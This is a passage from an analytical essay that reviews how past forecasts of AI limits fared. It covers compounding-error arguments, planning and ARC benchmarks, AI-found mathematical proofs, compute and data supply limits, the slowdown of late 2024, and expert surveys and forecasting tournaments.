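Some errors also matter more than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that most of the others become easier to predict as a text goes on. A 1,000-token answer with a 1% risk of error at every token would have a 0.004% chance of being correct, but the chance would be 40% if only 90 tokens carried that risk and the rest carried none. The team based this account on other researchers' findings and did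 not fit it to a benchmark, so it shows how the calculation could mislead more than it shows how models actually behave.

The independence assumption could also be too generous to the models. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on simple repetitive tasks, errors built up faster than independent errors would. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) identified a likely reason. The researchers gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and then named one word at a time. The model had to look up each number and add it to a running total. They supplied the plan and the knowledge, so only the execution could go wrong.

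Nearly all the models got the first step right. But without a chain of thought, even the best model had made an error by the fifteenth step more than half the time. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier answers. The more they planted, the more new mistakes the model made, and larger models had the same weakness. A network trained to continue a text in the most likely way may well continue a series of errors with another error.

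Reasoning models didn't have this weakness. Their accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained the models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or that the models stopped referring to their earlier answers.

The team also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, could not get beyond six. Among models that wrote one, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors had been independent and never corrected, it would have needed to get about 9,999 of every 10,000 steps right. This is the kind of long mechanical calculation that Dziri and colleagues had expected these models to fail at,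 although the task is artificial and a computer could in theory do much of it in parallel.

Sinha and colleagues also turned LeCun's sum around. Under the same assumptions, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

where p is its accuracy per step. The formula gives 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. On a benchmark of single steps, these improvements would be worth 0.9 and 0.09 percentage points, and the test would look saturated. Yet the feasible length grows tenfold each time.

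By this formula, the rise in METR's time horizon from one hour to 27 hours would require the error rate per step to fall by a factor of about 27. LeCun's assumptions are compatible with that growth or with none, depending on how quickly the error rate falls. His argument did not include a forecast of the error rate, so it gave no reason to expect progress to stop at any particular task length.

### Planning and unfamiliar puzzles

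Another critic, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, argued that language models retrieve plans resembling those in their training text and can't work out new ones. His group built *PlanBench* (2022) to test this. In its best-known problems, called Blocksworld, a model must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Another version gives the actions misleading names, which leaves the logic unchanged but removes the resemblance to familiar text.

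If models were retrieving plans, they should do far worse on the renamed version of Blocksworld, and they did. GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld tests. By September 2024, the best conventional language model solved 63% of the ordinary problems, and none solved even 5% of the renamed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the renamed ones. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, called this a "quantum improvement", but the model solved only 24% of a set of problems needing at least 20 steps. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024) also found clear gains but described o1 as "far from perfect".

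A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a respected conventional planning program. Renaming still lowered GPT-5's score, though less than it had for earlier models. Kambhampati's account was therefore a good description of models that answered immediately, but it held for about two years as a forecast about language models in general.

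François Chollet, then at Google, objected more broadly that a high score can reflect practice instead of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and published a set of puzzles called ARC to test it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised solutions are of little use. Chollet expected larger language models to make little progress and favoured systems that search for a short program to fit the examples.

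| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the first public contest | About 20% |
| Mid-2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI o3, early version | 76%, or 88% with 172 times the compute |
| April 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI o3, as released | About 3% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% |
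| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 85% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best leading model at launch | Below 1% |

For five years Chollet's forecast looked right, because language models grew much larger but hardly improved on ARC. Extrapolating the trend would have produced a similar forecast. OpenAI's general models had gained 5 points in four years, and at that pace they would have needed another 57 years to reach 76%, but they reached it in less than one year.

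After seeing o3's results, Chollet wrote that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. He also suggested that o3 was in effect searching through possible programs written in ordinary language. If so, he was right about what earlier models lacked, but a language model had now gained that ability. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of ARC's public practice puzzles, so its score doesn't measure how well it learns new skills from scratch.

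The later versions need some care as evidence because the ARC team designs each one around tasks that people find easy and current models fail. A score near zero at launch is therefore partly a result of how the team chose the tasks. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 85% in ten months. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player must discover. Its launch score below 1% shows a real gap between people and models in early 2026, but gives little indication of how long that gap will last.

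In June 2025, a team at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models had the same basic problem. The team tested models on puzzles that can be made gradually harder, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Conventional models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on the hardest. The team concluded that chains of thought delayed this collapse without removing the underlying limitation.

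*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that the model Claude Opus mostly wrote, attributed the models' failures to the test. A Tower of Hanoi with 10 discs takes at least 1,023 moves and one with 15 takes 32,767, so a full list of moves can be longer than a model is able to write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the scoring counted them as failures. The reply also argued that the length of a puzzle's solution is a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty. Each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, whereas a much shorter river crossing may require searching through many options.

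Sinha and colleagues offered a more useful explanation. The models followed the correct method for many moves before making a mistake, which suggests that they had the right plan but failed to execute it. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would finish the 10-disc puzzle 36% of the time and the 15-disc puzzle almost never. Even a model that understood the puzzle perfectly would therefore see its success rate collapse to zero on larger puzzles if it occasionally slipped. The failure still matters, because someone who needs 1,023 correct moves can't use a solution that goes wrong at move 400. But it is a problem of reliability, which the Apple team's experiment could not distinguish from an inability to reason.

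### Open problems in mathematics

The strongest evidence against the claim that neural networks only repeat familiar patterns comes from problems that nobody had solved. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, though on problems with known solutions. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* lists what followed in 2026. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Hundreds more results came in October.

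On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several checking programs, some written independently in different languages, had accepted the proof, and two other tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one.

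The compounding-error argument implies that such a proof is nearly impossible. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an independent and permanent error, the chance that all 17.4 million lines were correct would be about 3 in 100 million. But errors are not permanent when Lean checks the proof, because it rejects a faulty step and the model can then try another. In Dziri and colleagues' formula, the checker makes c large. Aaronson notes that, as of that day, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had.

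De Toffoli and Duede object that the proof gives people no insight. They think a proof should be something mathematicians can share and understand, and this one is too long and unclear for that. This is a serious objection to the value of the result, but it does not support the forecast that such systems could not find long, valid and new chains of reasoning, because no accepted proof existed for Claude to memorise.

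Few people without a theory of neural networks predicted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis either. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

### How sound observations led to wrong forecasts

Most of the critics had made accurate observations, but their forecasts failed because of one or more of three errors, each of which needs a different correction.

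Some people treated a limit on a single forward pass as a limit on the whole system. The TC⁰ theorem applies to the network, but people use the network together with the text it writes, and often with a calculator, a search program or a proof checker. A forecast that language models will fail at long multiplication is unclear unless the forecaster states which of these the model may use. The forecast was already false in 2023 for models with a calculator, but it was much more plausible for models that could not write out their steps.

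Others assumed that developers would keep the same training methods. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* shows how easily a failure caused by training can be mistaken for a flaw in the network's design. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, never from its own output. On a small planning task, models trained this way learned a shortcut that worked only when they were given the correct earlier tokens. They failed completely when they had to produce the whole answer themselves, even on problems like those in their training data. Both a transformer and Mamba, a network with a different design, failed in this way.

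Multiplication is a second example. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Stuart Shieber and Yejin Choi, who had also worked on *Faith and Fate*, trained GPT-2 Small to write out its working and then gradually removed the written steps. The model, over a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, ended up solving nine-digit by nine-digit problems with up to 99% accuracy while writing only the answer. It was tested on sizes it had practised, so it may not have learned a method that works at any length. But the experiment shows that the failure on numbers of this size came from the training, not the transformer.

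A third error, which requires no theory, is to treat a present failure as permanent. Before the Riemann proof, Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Claude could not, although it produced a new result about a related function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". This was a fair report of the attempt, but one failure was weak evidence about the following years. A failure is evidence of a lasting limit only if there is a reason why more compute, different training or added tools would not help, and the critics' reasons usually addressed only one of these.

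### Were the critics right about what was missing?

Defenders of the sceptical arguments can reasonably reply that the sceptics had said a bare language model lacked search, tools and explicit intermediate steps, and that the systems that succeeded had some or all of these. On this view, developers fixed the problem by adding what the critics had said was missing.

The record partly supports this. Dziri and colleagues recommended combining transformers with planning modules and with methods that revise their output. Kambhampati proposed pairing language models with programs that check their plans. Chollet had long called for search over programs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, makes the argument about the Riemann proof in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He points out that Claude relied on Lean, a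 symbolic program, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years. Alpöge also guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts the model could have done it alone.

But the reply doesn't fit every critic or every success. Dziri and colleagues had denied that written steps would solve the problem, and LeCun had expected a system that did not generate its answer token by token. GPT-5 wrote its own steps when it added 2,176 numbers, and the reasoning models that improved so much on PlanBench and ARC were still autoregressive transformers. In those cases, a language model could learn the missing part with a different kind of training.

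Even the critics who named the right remedy seldom forecast when developers would find it or how well it would work. Someone who heard in 2023 that language models could not plan would reasonably have expected them to plan poorly in 2026. A prediction that they would plan poorly until developers trained them to write long chains of thought would have been far more useful, and it was consistent with the critics' evidence.

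Marcus also makes a narrower prediction, which could still prove right or wrong, that methods relying on automatic checks like Lean's will help much less in business or biology. He made a similar prediction in 2024. Progress has so far been faster in mathematics and programming, as he predicted, but METR's results on hard-to-score tasks are evidence against the stronger view that progress will stay confined to those fields.

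## Predictions that data, compute or returns would run out

Other mechanism-informed forecasts were based on limits to the resources developers use, rather than limits of a network's architecture. Forecasters reasoned that a measured curve had risen because developers used more of some input, such as money, chips or text. They concluded that the curve's growth must slow because the input was finite or would soon cost more than anyone could pay.

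The premise of these predictions is usually sound, since no physical input can grow exponentially forever. But a shortage stalls progress only if nothing can replace the input, and supplies are much easier to estimate than substitutes, which may not exist yet.

### The cost of training compute

In May 2018 OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. Training AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, had taken 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit this growth, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

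Two months later, Carey (2018) estimated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long spending could keep up with the growth in compute. Compute for the largest training run was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would reach $20 billion, roughly the whole research budget of Amazon or Google, in about four years. In five to six years it would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

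Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At Google's cloud prices, a training run on the trend line would have cost $450 million by the end of 2021 and would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

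It had. The table extends the trend line that Lohn and Musser used and compares it with Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4, which had the largest known training run as of mid-2026. All figures are in petaflop/s-days.

| Model | 3.4-month doubling | Fourfold a year from GPT-3 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 20,000 | Starting point | 3,600 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 19 million | 180,000 | 230,000 |
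| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.6 billion | 4.3 million | 5.8 million |

The 2018 trend was therefore too high by a factor of about 80 for GPT-4 and almost 1,000 for Grok 4. But according to Epoch AI, the trend broke around 2018, when the largest runs still cost perhaps a two-thousandth of Carey's lower ceiling. Epoch's tentative explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up very quickly until they needed purpose-built clusters.

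AlphaGo Zero also distorted estimates of compute growth, because most of its compute went into simulating games. It was the largest run on OpenAI's chart, so it made growth look faster than it was. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), growth then appeared to have stalled in a 2021 analysis because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

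Carey presented the dates as upper bounds, and they were right in that sense. The cost argument was much less useful for predicting what came next. Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend more on efficient algorithms and specialised applications than on huge increases in compute. They suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products. GPT-4 came out 14 months later, trained with over 60 times as much compute as GPT-3. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

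Spending on the largest training runs grew more slowly than compute and remained far below US GDP. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of these runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) reported that by July 2026 the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4.

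Extrapolating training compute worked well when forecasters used more data and left out outliers. Someone fitting a trend when GPT-3 appeared would have found that compute was growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models in general and 6.9-fold for the largest. Extending these rates from GPT-3 gives 0.4 and 3.3 times the compute GPT-4 used. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended four- to fivefold growth a year as the baseline for forecasts. From GPT-3, that implies 4 to 13 million petaflop/s-days by July 2025, and Grok 4 fell within this range.

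### The supply of text

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. They made one projection from the past growth of training sets and another from the amount of text that future compute would require. Both gave a median date in 2024.

A 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, first published in 2022) predicted that data would run out between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Estimates of how much of the web developers could use had grown since 2022, though the web itself had not grown much. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than collections curated by people, and that a model could benefit from training on the same text several times.

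In the revision, Epoch AI estimated that the pages search engines index hold about 510 trillion tokens, 10 to 40% of them good enough to train on. After allowing for repetition, it put the effective stock at around 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, which would take them to 300 trillion in just under four years.

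By 2026 no known training set was close to that. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion, a growth rate of about 1.5-fold a year, well below the old trend. The formula that Villalobos and colleagues used puts Grok 4's training set at about 41 trillion tokens, if all its compute went into learning from text.

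But the effective stock counts text again each time a model trains on it. Without repeats, the good text on the indexed web is 10 to 40% of 510 trillion tokens, or 51 to 204 trillion, so DeepSeek's 33 trillion could be between a sixth and two-thirds of it. The leading American developers may well be using more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training sets for several of their largest models. The revised forecast is still unresolved because its range of dates has only just begun.

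Progress did not stall when the 2022 deadline passed, but the team had not predicted that it would. They gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would stop scaling. Both the team and Amodei rightly distinguished running out of text from an end to progress.

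Developers have so far found only partial substitutes for new human-written text in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises research showing that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on new text, but that further repeats soon add little. Developers can also have a model rewrite existing documents. In one set of experiments, described in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), the best mixtures of rewritten and natural text were about 30% rewritten, while rewritten text alone was worse than natural text. OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed doubts about relying on generated text, saying there would be "something very strange" about training a model on a quadrillion tokens of it (Fortune, 2024). Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that generated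 text can fully replace human text in pretraining.

The 2024 revision had pointed to a more promising route. It noted that models learned well from generated data where a computer could check the results, as in mathematics and programming, but that it was less clear whether this would extend to ordinary language. Reasoning models went on to improve fastest in mathematics and programming. This mechanism-informed forecast was better than the predicted dates for which the paper is mainly known.

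### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year, as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In December he told a conference that "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) quotes this remark in describing a shift from a shortage of compute to a shortage of text.

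OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* roughly estimates that it used about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4 had used over 60 times as much as GPT-3. With the exponent from 2020, a 15-fold increase in compute cuts loss by about 13% and a 60-fold increase by about 19%. People should therefore have expected a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even if the scaling law held perfectly. OpenAI did not publish the losses needed to check whether the law held.

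GPT-4.5 was also clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, at some things. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 37% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a month earlier, scored 87%, so OpenAI had already found a much cheaper way to improve on such problems.

One part of it was reinforcement learning, which needs problems with checkable answers but little new human writing. The other was having the model generate more reasoning before each answer. Epoch AI, in discussing an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes OpenAI's charts of how each affected o1's score on the same competition. Using 100 times as much compute raised the score from around 20% to around 80% when used for this reasoning, and from around 33% to around 66% when used for reinforcement learning.

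These methods have diminishing returns too, since each gain requires multiplying the compute again. Ord calculated that going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute, though Epoch AI thinks the returns might be higher. But developers had spent very little on either method before, so they could afford the first hundredfold increase, whereas a hundredfold increase in pretraining would have cost billions of dollars.

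GPT-5, released in August 2025, relied heavily on both. Epoch AI estimated that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch's capability index. That index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without long chains of thought. The reports of late 2024 were right that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller visible gains for the money, but they were a poor basis for predicting overall progress, which sped up. In the same December talk, Sutskever listed AI agents, generated data and compute at the time of use as possible successors to pretraining, and he did not predict a general stall.

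### Whether reinforcement learning would run out next

By early 2026 some forecasters expected reinforcement learning to reach its own limit. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* noted that time horizons had grown about 3.3-fold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. It argued that the faster pace depended on reinforcement learning taking up a small share of compute, which let developers expand it much faster than their total budgets.

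If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's training compute and grows 25-fold a year while the total grows fivefold, its share reaches 5% after one year and 25% after two. A third year at that rate would take it to 125%, so its growth must slow to that of the total before then. The author's best guess was that time horizons would start to grow more slowly in 2026 and return to doubling every seven months by 2027.

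METR's update of November 2026 gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, the same pace as before. Epoch AI's capability index also showed no slowdown. A cruder comparison is less clear. The longest horizon rose from just under five hours in November 2025 to 27 hours a year later, doubling about every 4.8 months. This is slower than the 3.5 months the post had measured but faster than seven months, and METR changed its tasks during that year. The forecast for 2026 looks wrong, or at best early, and the part about 2027 cannot be judged yet.

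Some readers of the post thought that 80% time horizons had already returned to their older, slower trend. The evidence for this is weak because METR's estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

The arithmetic about shares is correct, but it gives a date only if you know how large the share already is and how fast developers are learning to get more from each unit of compute. Outsiders knew neither. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argued that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute, because both had grown at constant rates since 2019. Since the paper was published, training compute has continued to grow about fivefold a year while time horizons have grown much faster than before. The ratio between the two growth rates has therefore not been constant in the short run, though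 it could still be over a longer period.

### How levelling curves can add up to a steady trend

OpenAI's 2018 analysis described an earlier period in which total compute kept growing even as successive training methods reached their limits. Between 2012 and 2014 most researchers trained networks on one to eight graphics chips. By 2016 the largest projects used up to 100, but splitting the training examples among still more chips brought diminishing returns. Researchers then found ways to use larger batches of examples, which, along with specialised chips, allowed further growth.

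The table gives a made-up example in which three methods each level off after four years. The numbers are doublings in some measure of ability.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Method C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

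In year 4, someone who studies only method A correctly sees that it is nearly exhausted but wrongly predicts a stall. Someone who extrapolates the total predicts four doublings a year and is right for two more years. This extrapolation fails in year 6 because nobody has found a method D. The totals up to then would be the same whether or not someone was about to find one.

When an AI method stops producing gains, a replacement has tended to arrive, partly because developers look harder for one. There are often early signs of the replacement. For example, researchers had shown the benefits of written intermediate steps more than two years before o1. A forecaster who sees one method levelling off can therefore check whether another already works at small scale.

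Past replacements don't guarantee the next one, and pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking all need compute. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year. Longer training runs account for a factor of about 1.4, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from more and better chips. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest runs can outgrow the supply only by taking a rising share of it.

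Epoch AI thinks the top developers may capture a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years. Growth in their compute would then depend more on how fast the industry can produce chips and data centres, on which spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI also expects longer construction times for data centres and chip factories to slow the growth of compute. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now. Better algorithms could make up for some of the slowdown, but only if they improve faster than they already do.

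## What surveyed experts and tournament forecasters predicted

Surveys, tournaments and forecasting websites have collected thousands of predictions about AI from researchers, professional forecasters and amateurs. Many respondents gave a number without explaining it, so their answers count as unaided judgment. Others wrote a few lines of reasoning, which sometimes show whether they extended a trend, argued from a mechanism or guessed.

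### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts ran similar surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading conferences or journals. The survey listed 39 tasks and asked each respondent when four of them would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could build a system for the task within a year. Respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each task. The team fitted a curve to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves for each task.

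Researchers expected AI to progress in mathematics much more slowly than it did. They expected to wait 22 years for AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, and gave even odds that it could solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years, by around 2050. Within about three years, AI had settled two Millennium Prize Problems. It settled the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis that November, with a proof certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities.

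Respondents to the 2016 survey predicted some milestones too late and others too early. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, but ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. They also expected AI to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, which researchers surveyed in 2023 still thought was in the future.

Small changes in wording moved the answers by decades. Respondents who were asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a combined 50% chance by 2047. For those asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though they suggest that thinking about specific jobs, or about adoption rather than feasibility, may have made people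 more cautious.

Forecasts also depended on how respondents expressed them. Those who named a year for each of three probabilities put the 50% date for AI doing every task 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of three periods put it 34 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey by another team, asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public" rather than when it would be feasible, so its dates can't be compared directly with those from 2016.

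People who had worked out a forecast from a trend or a mechanism would probably not change it this much in response to wording. In answer to a separate question about what had driven progress over the past decade, respondents said that the falling cost of computing had mattered most, but they did not have to base their dates on that answer.

The forecasts also shifted with events. Between 2016 and 2022, the year by which experts gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

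### Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money by forecasting accurately. The forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark.

For June 2022, the forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH, the set of competition problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, the set of exam-like questions. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions. The forecasters did better on the other two benchmarks. Progress was slightly faster than they expected on recognising actions in video, and slightly slower on classifying images altered to fool the network.

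Google published the 50.3% result for MATH on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Either way, the forecasters' distribution was too narrow, because it gave almost no weight to a jump that was about to happen. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain part of this, but not all of it. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety for a forecast made without that limit, and the group gave only about a 25% chance that the record would be above 50.3% in 2026.

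In 2021 forecasters had hardly any MATH results to extrapolate, but they could have looked at how scores on other benchmarks changed after release. On LAMBADA, which asks a model to guess the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That history was a good reason to allow for a big jump on MATH, though it wouldn't have singled out 50% as the likely score.

Steinhardt also forecast the following year's results, publishing the forecast and its reasoning in July 2022. The June 2023 result for MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but again far underestimated MMLU progress. Their July 2022 median was 72.5%, and GPT-4 reached 86.4%. Steinhardt had said at the time that 72.5%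 was too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

Steinhardt's forecast is one of the few numerical ones detailed enough to check the reasoning as well as the answer. For MATH, Steinhardt listed likely sources of improvement, such as larger models, more mathematical training text and better prompting, and estimated that together they could easily add 14 points, bringing the score to about 64%. Steinhardt's median forecast was higher than the list alone implied, presumably because it also took into account the overall pace of progress. The actual gain was about 19 points. Steinhardt later judged that most of the listed sources had contributed, but that the list had left out the extra general text that larger models train on. For MMLU, Steinhardt correctly expected the gains to come from better general models rather than from work aimed at the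 benchmark.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the largest test of forecasters on these questions, ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, discussed them in teams, and wrote down the main arguments.

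By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
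| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better on every question, though both groups underestimated progress. They did better partly because they kept up with the news. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Google had just announced, and many of them seem not to have noticed the announcement. There were also few specialists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that only five answered one of the questions about general AI and nine answered another.

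Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat simple trend extrapolation or a baseline that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have slightly beaten the no-change baseline, but there was no sign that it beat trend extrapolation.

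The choice of questions helped the simple rules, because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. Suppose ten questions each concern an event with a 3% chance. About 74% of the time, none of the events will happen, and someone who gave 0% to each will get a perfect score and beat someone who correctly gave 3%. Over many such sets, the 3% forecaster would win, but only narrowly, with an average Brier score of 0.0291 against 0.0300.

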